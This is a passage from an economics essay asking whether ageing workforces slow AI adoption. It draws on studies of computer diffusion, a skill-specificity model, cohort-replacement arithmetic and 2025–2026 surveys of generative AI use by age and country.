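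Age is therefore unlikely to delay AI's arrival, but it could still affect the intensity of use, which already differs widely between countries. In Comin and Mestieri's estimates, intensity reflects everything that keeps a country below the common curve after a technology arrives. They mention taxes, lobbying by threatened industries, lack of credit and missing complements, such as roads for cars. Intensity would also fall if older workers avoided a tool that their firm had already paid for, but country-level data could not separate this from the other causes.

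In Comin and Mestieri's model, a country that always uses technologies less intensively is poorer but grows just as fast in the long run. Lower intensity slows growth only while the economy is moving to its new level, which is when a takeoff would happen. If an ageing country used AI so lightly that its output rose fivefold over nine years instead of tenfold, its growth would average about 20 percent a year instead of 29. That is roughly the same rate as if the full tenfold rise had taken 13 years.

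## Must a new technology wait for older workers to retire?

The age of the workforce hardly matters if people already in work learn a new tool when it arrives. Otherwise, the tool spreads only as younger workers replace them, which takes decades. Studies of individual workers, most of them about computers, can show whether older workers avoid a new technology, while national figures cannot.

An older worker might sensibly decide not to learn the new technology because she will soon retire or is already very good at the old method.

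### Fewer years to earn back the effort

Suppose an office worker earns $60,000 a year and her firm offers her a new program. She works a fifth more slowly for a year while she learns it, which costs $12,000. After that she produces 10 percent more, worth $6,000 a year. She needs two more years to earn back the cost, so if she retires at 65, she has to start by 62 to break even.

A reasonable guess for the gain from computers is 10 percent. The Princeton economist Alan Krueger estimated that Americans who used a computer at work in the 1980s earned roughly 10 to 15 percent more than similar workers who did not. Some of that difference may be because employers gave computers to their most capable staff.

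If the firm closes her department and she retrains as a data analyst, two years on half pay will cost her $60,000. With a gain of $6,000 a year, she would need ten years to recover that, so she would have to start retraining by 53 to break even by 65.

In a workforce spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 64, about 7 percent of workers are past 62 and 27 percent are past 53. The payback horizon, meaning the years a worker has left to profit from a new skill, therefore rules out very few people when a tool is easy to learn, but many more when the technology demands a change of career. If learning a chatbot takes a week, the lost work costs about $1,150, and a gain of about $115 a week repays it in ten weeks.

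Young workers can also have little time to benefit from learning a new technology. If a better program will replace the current one in three years, a 30-year-old has only those three years to benefit from learning the current one, the same as a 62-year-old who retires at 65.

In *The Impact of Technological Change on Older Workers* (2003), the economist Leora Friedberg used American surveys to look for the effect of this horizon. She concluded that approaching retirement, and not age alone, explained why older workers used computers less than mid-career workers. In a 1999 draft, she described the rate of computer use as surprisingly flat over most ages, with a decline among the oldest workers. If people found computers harder with every year of age, or every year since leaving school, use should have fallen steadily from middle age.

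Computer users also retired later. People who planned to work longer may have been more willing to learn, or learning may have kept them in work. To separate these explanations, Friedberg, in an early draft, looked at how many mid-career workers in the same type of job used computers, since one person's retirement plans cannot change that number. She estimated that using a computer cut the probability of retiring by about 30 percent. Her working paper, Friedberg (2001), also reports that computer use seems to lower the chance of retirement directly.

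In 1979, when all German employees could claim unemployment benefits for at most 12 months, workers of every age used information technology at about the same rate. During the 1980s and early 1990s, the government extended benefits for older workers and then for progressively younger ones. This made it easier to stop work early and so left less time to benefit from learning a new technology. In *The Effects of Changes in the Unemployment Compensation System*, Spitz (2005) found that the use of information technology then grew more slowly in the groups that gained longer benefits. Those groups caught up after a reform cut benefits in April 1997. Their ability to learn had presumably not changed, so Spitz suggests that incentives may matter more than innate ability in explaining why older employees used the technology less.

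Other studies disagree about whether older workers lagged much. Borghans and ter Weel (2002), in *Do older workers have more trouble using a computer than younger workers?*, found that age made no difference to computer use in Britain once they allowed for wages and the tasks in each job. Older workers had weaker computer skills, but this did not lower their wages. A survey of the printing industry and wholesale trade, *ICT and older workers*, found that older workers used information technology less, chose simpler applications and had more difficulty using them. Both can be true, because someone can use a computer as often as her colleagues and still struggle with it.

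### Skills tied to the old method

A newspaper typesetter with 25 years' experience might earn $70,000 on the old machines but $45,000 as a beginner on a computer. He may do best to keep using the old machines, even if the computer is better. A school leaver would be a beginner on either, so he has no experience to lose by choosing the computer.

Chari and Hopenhayn (1991) model this problem in *Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and Diffusion of New Technology*. "Vintage human capital" means skills that are specific to one generation of technology. In the model, skilled workers end up spread across old and new technologies, with most using ones that are neither the newest nor the oldest. A technology therefore reaches its peak use some time after it appears.

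When new technologies arrive faster, skilled workers shift towards the recent ones and diffusion speeds up. Rapid improvement in AI would therefore shorten the wait, because skills in an old method would lose their value sooner.

### What happened when offices got computers

*Computerization, Obsolescence, and the Length of Working Life* (Hudomiet and Willis, 2021) tracked computer use in 191 American occupations from 1984 to 2017. It compared workers aged 50 to 69 with workers aged 40 to 49 in the same occupation. If 70 percent of secretaries in their forties used a word processor and 60 percent of older secretaries did, the "knowledge gap" would be 10 percentage points.

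The gap was largest in the 1980s and early 1990s, especially in highly skilled jobs, and had mostly disappeared by the mid-2010s. The measure assumes that everyone under 50 who needed a computer could use one, so the true gap was probably larger at its peak.

Part of this convergence came from cohort replacement, since almost everyone over 50 in 1984 had retired by 2015. But older workers must also have learned to use computers. A 60-year-old worker in 2015 had left high school in about 1973, before personal computers were on sale to offices, yet workers of that age used computers about as much as colleagues in their forties did. Hudomiet and Willis note that virtually everyone who had retired since the invention of the digital computer and knew how to use one had learned at work.

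*The IT Revolution and Labor Market Activity of Older Workers* (2021), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports that gaps in IT knowledge raised the share of workers aged 50 to 69 who retired each year from about 8 percent to over 9 percent. A gap of 10 points also lowered their annual wages by between 2.5 and 7 percent. Workers aged 60 to 64 were among the hardest hit, perhaps because companies, like the workers themselves, had little time to recoup the cost of retraining before retirement.

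Early retirement by workers who haven't learned a new technology speeds up its diffusion a little, because it removes them from the workforce. It also lowers output, because they stop producing.

### Factories after 1900 and computers after 1980

Using a computer in the same job is easier than moving into a new job that computers have created. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) studied moves into new jobs by comparing two periods when technology changed which jobs American employers wanted to fill. Electricity and the assembly line transformed manufacturing after 1900, and information and communications technology (ICT) spread through offices after 1980.

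The study used census records of working men aged 16 to 64. For the early period, it measured the exposure of each of 201 occupations by the share of its workers who were in manufacturing in 1900. Millwrights, machinists and toolmakers were among the most exposed. For the later period, it measured the exposure of 310 occupations by how much the industries that employed them spent on information and communications technology (ICT). It then calculated how much faster exposed occupations grew over the next 40 years.

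The table shows the extra employment growth in an occupation that is one standard deviation more exposed than another. A standard deviation is a common measure of distance from the average. Growth is in log points, which are close to percentages for changes this small.

| Group | Manufacturing, after 20 years | Manufacturing, after 40 years | ICT, after 20 years | ICT, after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
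| All men | 15.3 | 19.0 | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| Aged 16–29 | 16.7 | 20.5 | 5.2 | 14.1 |
| Aged 30–64 | 12.1 | 16.9 | 1.5 | 6.2 |

Factory occupations made most of their gains within 20 years, and older men moved into them almost as readily as younger men. ICT occupations barely grew faster than others until after 2000. Their growth then came mainly from younger men, and the estimates for older men are too small to distinguish from zero.

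Wages help to explain the delay. Pay in ICT-intensive occupations rose quickly between 1980 and 1990, long before employment did. Employers wanted these workers early but could not get them. If employers had simply been slow to adopt computers, pay would have risen as slowly as employment. In the early period, manufacturing wages rose little relative to others, because enough workers moved into manufacturing. The wage evidence for that period is thinner, since the census did not ask about income before 1940 and Adão and colleagues had to use published wage indices.

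They doubted that changing jobs was simply easier in 1900, since many men had to leave the countryside for a city to work in a factory, and they had less insurance against a bad move. They also considered whether ICT inherently favoured young workers, but in a 2012 German survey, older and younger people in similar occupations used computers and the internet about equally.

They favor skill specificity as the explanation. They scored occupations on how much manual, routine and cognitive work each involved, and calculated the "task distance" between them. The distance is the sum of *x* × ln(*x*/*y*) over the three kinds of task, where *x* and *y* are the shares of that kind in the two occupations.

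Suppose a farm labourer's work is 70 percent manual, 20 percent routine and 10 percent cognitive, a machinist's is 50, 40 and 10 percent, and an engineer's is 10, 20 and 70 percent. The labourer's distance is then about 0.10 from the machinist and 1.17 from the engineer, about twelve times as far.

Nearly 40 percent of the men in the 1900 sample were farmers or farm labourers, and the factory jobs were fairly close to what they already did. After 1980, the tasks in ICT-intensive jobs were much further from those in the rest of the economy. Within the later period, too, exposure to ICT raised employment less and wages more in occupations with greater task distance.

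Some of the measurements are rough. The ten occupations ranked most exposed to ICT include clergy, hairdressers and kindergarten teachers, because the measure is based on what industries buy rather than what their workers do. Adão and colleagues got similar results for employment when they ranked occupations by cognitive work instead, which put engineers and chemists near the top. They also had to apply task descriptions from the 1970s to jobs in 1900.

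The age groups contain different people at each census. Every man aged 30 to 64 in 2019 had been in his twenties or younger in 1980, so the later figures for "older" men are little evidence about men who were already in mid-career when computers arrived. Adão and colleagues therefore also followed men born in the same year across censuses. Differences between birth years accounted for 97 percent of the variation in how fast men moved into ICT-intensive occupations, but only 36 percent for manufacturing. In the earlier period, men of different generations moved at similar rates. These results are better evidence than the age-group figures that the spread of computers depended on new entrants.

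The pattern also appeared outside the United States. In 17 rich countries, employment in the most cognitive occupations grew 73 percent faster among workers under 40 than among older ones. In Germany, occupations more exposed to information and communication technology took on more young trainees.

The payback horizon cannot explain it either. A man of 35 had thirty years to profit from a new career, long enough to recoup the cost of even the expensive retraining in the data analyst example. If men in their thirties and forties did not move, something other than approaching retirement held them back.

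### How skill specificity sets the speed

Adão and colleagues built a model to test whether skill specificity alone could produce both histories. The economy has an old technology and an improved one, and every worker has a type of skill that suits one better than the other. Young people choose their skills when they start work, based on the wages they expect over their careers. After that their skills are fixed, so they can move to the other technology only with the skills they have.

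In simplified form, the supply of workers from each generation to the improved technology is:

supply = *η* × (extra pay today) + *ψ* × (extra pay expected over a career, at the time of entry)

The first term applies to everyone. In it, *η* (eta) measures how readily people move with their existing skills. It is high if skills transfer easily and close to zero if they are very specific, in which case only new entrants can respond. The second term, with *ψ* (psi), applies once, when a generation starts work.

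When the new technology arrives, employers offer extra pay to attract workers. If *η* is high, experienced workers move at once and the extra pay soon disappears. If *η* is zero, they don't move and the extra pay stays high. This draws more young people into the new occupations, where employment grows slowly as they replace older workers. So the more specific workers' skills are, the more the economy depends on new entrants.

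In the model, one worker in 36 leaves each year, so a 29-year-old works until 65 on average. With *η* at zero, the model closely reproduces the US pattern after 1980, including the early rise in wages and the late rise in employment. With a very high *η* and nothing else changed, it reproduces the pattern after 1900.

Adão and colleagues also tried cheaper training for the young, faster generational turnover, and goods and workers that substitute more easily for one another. None of these changes reproduced both the older men's rapid move into factories and the small rise in wages. They acknowledge they have not shown that task distance accounts for the whole difference in *η*.

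When *η* is zero, workers alive when the technology arrives can expect to miss half of the total adjustment during their careers. Raising *η* to 3 cuts the missed share to a quarter and reduces the loss of well-being from the slow transition by about a third.

Retraining has a similar effect. In one version of the model, some experienced workers can choose their skills again when the technology arrives, as if they were new entrants. With the values used for ICT, the equations imply that if a quarter of experienced workers did so, about 45 percent of the eventual shift would happen immediately. This share is larger than a quarter because those who retrain are responding to unusually high pay.

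In the model, workers of every age have the same chance of leaving each year, so older workers expect as many years to benefit from retraining as younger ones. The model therefore shows that specific skills can slow a transition even if people close to retirement are not reluctant to retrain, but it probably overstates how much retraining older workers would choose to do.

### How long replacement takes

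A simple calculation, not taken from any of these studies, shows how much depends on whether people already in work learn. Suppose every new entrant uses AI from the first day. Each year entrants make up a share *n* of the workforce, and a share *r* of the remaining non-users learn. After *t* years, the share of the workforce using AI is:

1 − exp(−(*r* + *n*) × *t*)

If careers last 45 years and the workforce stays the same size, *n* is about 2.2 percent. In an ageing country with fewer young people, it might be 1.5 percent. If nobody already in work learns, half the workforce uses AI after 32 years in the first country and 46 years in the second. If 10 percent of non-users learn each year, these times fall to 5.7 and 6.0 years, and the gap between the countries shrinks from 14 years to about four months.

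To do the same calculation for real countries, we can take the CIA World Factbook's count of children under 15 and divide it by 15. This gives a rough number of people entering the workforce each year, ignoring migration and people who never take a job.

| Country | Entrants a year, as a share of working-age people | Years until half use AI, if no one already in work learns | If 2% of non-users learn each year | If 10% learn each year |
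|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1.0% | 68 | 23 | 6.3 |
| Japan | 1.4% | 50 | 20 | 6.1 |
| United States | 1.8% | 39 | 18 | 5.9 |
| India | 2.4% | 29 | 16 | 5.6 |
| Nigeria | 4.8% | 14 | 10 | 4.7 |

The formula assumes that workers are equally likely to leave at any age, but the oldest leave first, and none of them would use AI at the start. If 2.2 percent of workers left each year, always the oldest, it would still take about 23 years for half the workforce to use AI with new entrants equal to 2.2 percent of the workforce each year, and about 30 years with 1.5 percent. Both times are shorter than those the formula gives.

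Extra pay would speed up the shift further by drawing young people into the jobs where they are needed. In Adão and colleagues' equations, with *η* at zero, half of the eventual shift takes about 12 years if entrants are 2.2 percent of the workforce a year and 15 years if they are 1.5 percent. An older country is still slower, but by about three years instead of 14.

A takeoff in output depends much more on how fast everyone learns than on how many workers enter the workforce. Even if 10 percent of non-users learn to use AI each year, it will take 19 years to reach nine-tenths of the workforce in the country with more entrants and 20 years in the other. A tenfold rise in output would average about 13 percent growth a year over 19 years and about 12 percent over 20. Both rates are far below 30 percent, and the difference in age structure accounts for only about one point of the shortfall.

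The size of *r* depends on what "using AI" means. Office workers who had left school before personal computers existed learned to use them in their own jobs, although it took years, but few men in mid-career moved into the new occupations that computers helped to create. The right-hand columns of the table are the better guide if AI is mostly a tool that people add to the job they have, and the left-hand column is better if AI requires them to change occupations.

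### Is AI more like a computer or a factory?

Adão and colleagues end by asking whether the transition to AI will be fast, as it was for innovations in manufacturing, or slow, as it was for those in ICT. There are good arguments for both.

As in the early factories, people can start using AI with skills they already have. Users ask for what they want in ordinary language. A 60-year-old bookkeeper who never learned to program can describe a spreadsheet and get one. She can also ask the system how to use it.

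Experience may even help. An accountant with thirty years of practice can notice that an AI-drafted tax return looks wrong, while a new graduate may not know what a right one looks like. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found evidence consistent with this in American payrolls. Employment has risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentoring. It has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, such as that in textbooks and written procedures. The economists suggest that AI is good at reproducing what people have written down.

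However, checking work is a different skill from doing it. Suppose the accountant used to prepare four returns a day and must now approve fifty. She cannot rework each one, so she has to judge which returns are likely to contain errors and what kinds of errors an AI system makes. These may differ from the trainees' mistakes she is used to, which were often easy to spot.

Delegation also takes practice. To hand a week's work to an AI system, someone has to say exactly what the finished job looks like, divide it into parts and choose which decisions to keep. Managers, who tend to be older, have spent years doing this with people. A specialist of the same age who has always done the work herself may find delegating as unfamiliar as the typesetter found the computer.

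AI could also change which jobs exist. An insurance clerk whose work AI takes over entirely may find openings only in fields such as nursing or electrical repair, which are far from her old tasks by Adão and colleagues' measure. At 55, she would need many years in a new career to recoup the cost of switching, however easy the AI itself is to use.

Their model suggests that if a technology needs very specific skills, pay in the occupations it favours should jump first, with employment following years later and mostly among the young. If older workers move early, the transition should be quick. So far employers have adjusted employment more than base pay in the occupations most exposed to AI, so the early jump in wages that came with computers has not appeared. But the data cover less than four years. They also rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do rather than by how much extra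 demand it creates, so the comparison with computers is loose.

On balance, AI looks closer to the factory for people who use it in their current jobs, and closer to the computer for people who have to find new ones. More capable AI might force more people to find new jobs, making skill specificity a bigger problem over time.

### Fewer young workers to do the replacing

Cohort replacement depends on firms hiring young people. In the occupations where AI can do the most, American firms are hiring fewer of them.

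*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and employment at ages 35 to 40 grew by as much as 11 percent across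 all occupations.

Firms did this mainly by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing workers. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these patterns without claiming that AI caused them. Some differences between exposed and less exposed occupations began before ChatGPT, around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records, which include more large firms. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology companies, so a slump in technology hiring cannot be the whole explanation.

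Suppose entrants to an occupation fell by the same 19 percent, from 2.2 to 1.8 percent of its workforce a year. If nobody already in the occupation learned to use AI, half its workers would use it after 39 years instead of 32. If 10 percent of non-users learned each year, the time would rise only from 5.7 years to 5.9. Hiring may well have fallen by more than 19 percent, because a drop in employment usually lags behind a drop in hiring.

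A firm that stops hiring junior staff because AI does their work has adopted AI without waiting for anyone to retire. But it loses its future supply of experienced people. An audit firm that takes on no trainees in 2026 will have no auditor with ten years' experience in 2036 unless it recruits one from a competitor, and its competitors may have stopped training people too. If experienced people are still needed to check AI's work by then, the shortage will be worst in countries where many of them are about to retire.

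## How large is the age gap in AI use, and how much does it explain between countries?

If people already in work learn a new tool within a few years, the age of a workforce hardly affects how fast the tool spreads. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 give a first idea of how many have learned to use generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or code on request. In these surveys, the gap in use between age groups was 53.6 percentage points across the populations of OECD countries in 2025, but 14 points among workers in seven rich countries.

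### The whole population and the workforce

In the OECD figures, AI use differs much more by age than by anything else. The gaps by education and by income are about 21 points each, and the gap between men and women is 4.2 points. ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, reports from the same body of data that 36.8 percent of people used generative AI in 2025, but only 14 percent of those aged 55 to 75 did. If the OECD's older group covers the same ages, about 68 percent of its youngest group used generative AI.

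Much of this gap comes from whether people are studying, working or retired. Three-quarters of students used generative AI, compared with 41.1 percent of people in employment, 36.7 percent of the unemployed, and 12.5 percent of retired and other inactive people. Suppose the youngest group is half students and half workers, and the oldest is half workers and half retirees. If everyone used AI at the average rate for their situation, 58 percent of the youngest group and 27 percent of the oldest would use it. The gap would be 31 points, even though young and old workers in this example are equally likely to use AI.

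The example can't fully separate age from circumstances. Retired people may use AI less because they are old, rather than because they have no job to use it in. But how fast output takes off depends mainly on people who produce something. Employers can adopt AI even if retirees never use it, and the essays students write with it don't yet raise GDP.

### Workers in seven countries

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed workers in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. They collected about 5,000 responses per country in May and June 2025 and about 3,000 in January and February 2026. Everyone in the sample was aged 18 to 67 (18 to 63 in France) and had been at work the week before. The researchers briefly defined generative AI, giving ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and then asked, "Do you use Generative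 AI for your job?"

In early 2026, 43 percent of American workers and 32 percent of European workers said they used AI. The average across the seven countries was 34 percent. Workers aged 45 and under were 14 points more likely to use AI than older workers, and the pattern was similar across countries. If older workers make up 45 percent of the workforce, this gap and average imply that about 40 percent of younger workers and 26 percent of older ones use AI.

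Age mattered less than education. University graduates were 25 percentage points more likely to use AI than other workers, while men were only 4 points more likely than women.

The 14-point gap between the two groups is not adjusted for differences in schooling or occupation. In most rich countries, older workers are less likely to have a degree. If the share of graduates were 10 points lower in the older group, that alone would account for 2.5 of the 14 points.

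The survey probably also understates the age gap because Bick and colleagues used a commercial panel that recruits people online, and a 60-year-old who avoids computers is unlikely to join one. They weighted the answers to match each country's workforce by age and other characteristics, but weighting cannot add people who never join. The bias may be small, since ChatGPT use among their US respondents closely matched that in a survey that picked addresses at random and included people without internet access.

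Some workers also use AI without knowing it, for instance when a search engine puts an AI-written summary above its results. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound.

### The gap among Korean workers

South Korea is a good place to look for an effect of age because its population is old. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the country's central bank in May and June 2025. They found that 51.8 percent had used generative AI for work at some point, and 37.4 percent had used it in the previous week. In the same weeks, about 39 percent of American workers told Bick and colleagues that they used it for their jobs. The questions differed, but Korean workers were not obviously behind.

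In Korea, younger workers were much more likely to use AI than older ones. Suh and Oh compared workers with the same education, income, occupation, industry and firm size, along with several other characteristics. Workers in their twenties were 32 percentage points more likely to use AI than similar workers in their fifties, those in their thirties 23 points and those in their forties 14 points. Workers aged 60 and over were 2 points less likely to use AI than those in their fifties, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

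Weighting these estimates by the size of each age group gives a gap of about 22 points between workers under 50 and those aged 50 and over. That is larger than the 14-point gap in the seven-country survey, even though Suh and Oh adjusted for schooling and jobs.

Friedberg found that American workers' use of computers dropped only near retirement. In Korea, by contrast, AI use falls steadily from the twenties to the fifties and then levels off. A 42-year-old has more than twenty years to benefit from a tool that takes perhaps a week to learn, so approaching retirement can't explain why she uses it less than a 28-year-old colleague.

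Suh and Oh suggest that younger generations find it easier to learn a new digital tool because they grew up with them. If so, the gap is a cohort effect and will close as older workers retire. But a survey taken in a single month would show the same gap if AI suited junior work better. For example, a 28-year-old may spend her day drafting reports, while her 50-year-old manager spends his in meetings. She may then use AI less after she is promoted, and the gap would persist.

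### Is the gap closing?

Bick and colleagues combined their 2025 and 2026 responses to make the age groups larger, so the 14 points are an average over both surveys and don't show a trend.

The gap between men and women suggests that differences in AI use between groups can shrink. Bick and colleagues note that their 4-point gap is smaller than the one Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found in surveys of Danish workers from 2023 and 2024. But Denmark was not in the seven-country survey, so some of the difference may be between countries rather than over time. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that younger workers used AI more than older ones.

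The age gap could also stay wide for a while even if older workers are catching up. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last people adopt them. Suppose older workers follow this S-shaped path a fixed number of years behind younger ones, with 26 percent of them using AI when 40 percent of younger workers do. The gap would have been 4 or 5 points when 10 percent of younger workers used AI. It would peak at 16 points, with 58 percent of younger workers and 42 percent of older workers using AI, and fall to 7 points once 90 percent of younger workers used it. The 14-point gap is therefore close to the widest this lag can produce, and a slightly wider gap next year would not mean that older workers had stopped learning to use AI.

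The share of American workers using AI rose by 3.6 points in the eight months between the two surveys, or about 5.5 points a year. At that rate, older workers would need about two and a half years to gain 14 points and reach the level younger workers have now. In Germany, France and Italy, the share rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 points over the same eight months. Even at the top of that range, a 14-point gain would take about eight years.

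Almost everyone over 45 was already in the workforce when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so few of the older users can have come from cohort replacement. If 26 percent of this group had started using AI by early 2026, about 9 percent of the remaining non-users learned to use it each year. That is close to the 10 percent rate at which age structure hardly mattered in the earlier calculation. The rate may fall, since the keenest people probably learned first.

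### How much of the gap between countries comes from age

The share of workers using AI was on average 10.9 points lower in the six European countries than in the United States. Bick and colleagues used a method called the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition to estimate how much of this was a composition effect. For each characteristic, such as being over 45, the method calculates:

points explained = (share of workers with the characteristic in Europe − share in the United States) × (effect of the characteristic on AI use in the United States)

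Suppose 50 percent of workers in a European country are over 45, compared with 40 percent in the United States, and workers over 45 are 14 percentage points less likely to use AI. Age then accounts for 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 points of the gap in AI use between the two countries. Bick and colleagues made this calculation for age, education, sex, occupation, industry and firm size together, using a regression to estimate the effect of each with the others held constant. The part of the gap these factors don't explain is what would remain if Europe had the same mix of workers and firms as the United States.

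| Source of the gap | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Occupation, industry and firm size | 4.1 |
| Age, education and sex | 2.0 |
| Not explained by the mix of workers and firms | 4.8 |
| Total | 10.9 |

Age can account for only part of the 2 points in the second row. The European countries would need about 14 points more workers over 45 than the United States for age alone to produce that difference. Education probably accounts for more, because a country with 10 points fewer graduates would have about 2.5 points less AI use, nearly twice the effect of having 10 points more workers over 45.

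Countries differ widely from the average. The mix of workers and firms accounted for the entire gap in Sweden but none of it in the United Kingdom, where workers would have used AI even less with the American mix.

The effect of age in this calculation is small relative to a takeoff. If the share of American workers over 45 were 10 percentage points higher, 41.6 percent of workers would use AI instead of 43 percent. Bick and colleagues estimated from workers' own reports that AI saves 2.3 percent of all working time in the United States. If that saving fell in proportion to AI use, it would shrink by less than a tenth of a percentage point of working time.

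The difference between a very old and a very young workforce could be larger. If the share of workers over 45 were 30 percentage points higher in one country than in another, the share using AI would be about 4 points lower by the seven-country estimate, or 6 to 7 points lower using the Korean age gap of 22 points. That would be noticeable, but AI use differs between countries by tens of points.

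This method assumes that a worker's age affects only that worker. If a 62-year-old director refuses to buy AI for a department of 30-year-olds, the method attributes the young workers' lower use to industry or firm size, or leaves it unexplained, instead of counting it as an effect of age. The American lead is smaller in private use than at work, which suggests that the unexplained part has more to do with workplaces than with people's attitudes. When Bick and colleagues also accounted for whether employers encouraged AI use, the decomposition explained nearly the whole gap.

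### Old countries and young countries

The seven countries are all rich and have fairly old populations, but Microsoft publishes estimates for a much wider range of countries. The table combines those estimates, from *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), with median ages from the CIA World Factbook. Its last three columns cover people aged 15 to 64.

| Country | Median age | Using AI, first half of 2025 | Using AI, first quarter of 2026 | Rise in points |
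|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 49.9 | 16.7% | 22.5% | 5.8 |
| South Korea | 45.5 | 25.9% | 37.1% | 11.2 |
| United States | 38.9 | 26.3% | 31.3% | 5.0 |
| India | 29.8 | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| Nigeria | 19.3 | 8.7% | 10.1% | 1.4 |

Of the five countries, the two youngest have the lowest AI use and the slowest growth. South Korea has the highest use and gained nearly twice as many percentage points as Japan, which had the next largest rise. *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (Nam, 2026) reports that South Korea reached 40.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026, against 18.8 percent for the world. IT之家's news report *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives 33.0 percent for the United States and 24.7 percent for Japan in the same quarter.

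Japan is the only old country in the table with lower AI use than a younger rich one, trailing the United States by 8.3 percentage points. If the share of working-age people over 45 were 20 points higher in Japan than in the United States, a 14-point gap in AI use between younger and older people would lower Japan's AI use by 2.8 points, a third of the difference. By the same reasoning, South Korea should also be behind the United States, but it is 7.6 points ahead.

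Microsoft attributes the recent rise in AI use in South Korea and Japan to models getting better at Korean and Japanese. ChatGPT use in South Korea surged after the release of GPT-5, which was much better at Korean than earlier models. In Japanese, accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge rose from about 50 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 80 percent with GPT-4o, and on a harder test GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English. Microsoft sells AI products, and its evidence is mostly that use rose after the models improved. Japan also introduced new national AI policies over the same period. Still, age cannot explain why use suddenly grew faster, because both populations were as old after these releases as before them.

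Young countries face more basic obstacles, such as limited internet access. Microsoft reports that 27.5 percent of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4 percent in the poorer "Global South". Internet access was 90.1 percent in the North and 65.7 percent in the South. Dividing use by access gives about 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South, which shrinks the gap from 12 percentage points to 7. This adjustment is rough because the internet figures cover people of all ages.

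A younger population may still increase AI use once people are online. Liu and Wang (2026) measured interest in generative AI across countries using 2024 web traffic and Google Trends data, and found that countries with a larger share of young people used it more. This fits the OECD figures, since web traffic includes students doing homework. It is weaker evidence of how soon firms in a young country will use AI.

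### What Microsoft's figures measure

Microsoft estimates AI use from recorded visits to 19 AI tools, mainly on Windows computers, rather than from surveys, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). It then scales the numbers up to allow for phones and other devices. Someone who opened ChatGPT once in the period counts the same as someone who uses it all day.

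Where Microsoft has too little data on a country, it substitutes the regional average. Nigeria and 11 other West African countries, including Ghana, Mali and Togo, all have the same figure for the first quarter of 2026, 10.1 percent. The Nigerian figure in the table is therefore an estimate for West Africa and cannot be used to tell how Nigeria's age structure affects its use of AI.

The figures also leave out everyone over 64. Japan has about 50 people aged 65 and over for every 100 of working age. If 12.5 percent of those older people used AI, the same share as among retired and inactive people in the OECD, about 21 percent of Japanese aged 15 and over would use it, compared with 24.7 percent of those aged 15 to 64. Leaving out older people makes AI use look more widespread in the populations of old countries than it is. This matters much less when comparing workforces, though the figures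 still miss the many Japanese who work past 64.

A country can also rank higher on Microsoft's list than in surveys of workers or firms. In Microsoft's figures for early 2026, 47.8 percent of working-age people in France used AI, compared with 31.3 percent in the United States. Yet in the survey by Bick and colleagues, France was one of the three countries with the smallest shares of workers using AI for their jobs. Poland was level with Germany and the United States on Microsoft's list. But a European Union survey in early 2025 found that fewer than 10 percent of Polish firms with at least ten employees used any AI, compared with 26 percent in Germany.

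Some of these differences come from the methods. The firm survey predates Microsoft's figures by a year and counts older kinds of AI, such as speech recognition. Many visits to AI tools also have nothing to do with work, so the surveys of workers and firms are the better guide to effects on output. In those surveys, richer countries tend to use AI more, as they did with earlier technologies. Turkey has one of the youngest populations in the firm survey, but its firms are among the least likely to use AI.

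### How much people use it

Counting users can hide large differences in how much they use AI. Bick and colleagues estimated that American workers spent 5.2 percent of their working hours using AI in early 2026, about twice the share in the United Kingdom, Sweden and the Netherlands, and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy. But the share of American workers who used AI at all was no more than 1.7 times the share in any of these countries.

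Differences between age groups may be larger than they look for the same reason. Among Korean workers who used AI, Suh and Oh found that it had cut working time by 3.8 percent on average, and that the saving did not vary significantly with age when experience was held constant. But workers with 20 more years of experience saved about 1.9 percentage points less. Since older workers usually have more experience, they probably save less time in practice.

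Suh and Oh also asked users to rate their current output, taking their output before AI as 100. After adjusting for differences in their jobs, users in their twenties reported output about 6 points higher than users in their fifties, while those in their thirties reported 5 points higher and those in their forties 3.5. These are workers' own estimates and may be generous. Suh and Oh found almost no relation between the time workers saved and the extra output they reported (a correlation of 0.008), and they conclude that much of the saved time became leisure during working hours.

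If older users do less with AI than younger ones, an aging workforce reduces total AI use by more than it reduces the number of users. In the earlier example, 40 percent of younger workers and 26 percent of older workers use AI, and older workers make up 45 percent of the workforce. Raising the older group's share to 55 percent lowers the number of users by about 4 percent. If older users also spent half as much time with AI as younger users, total time spent with AI would fall by about 10 percent.

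## Does an older population speed up automation instead?

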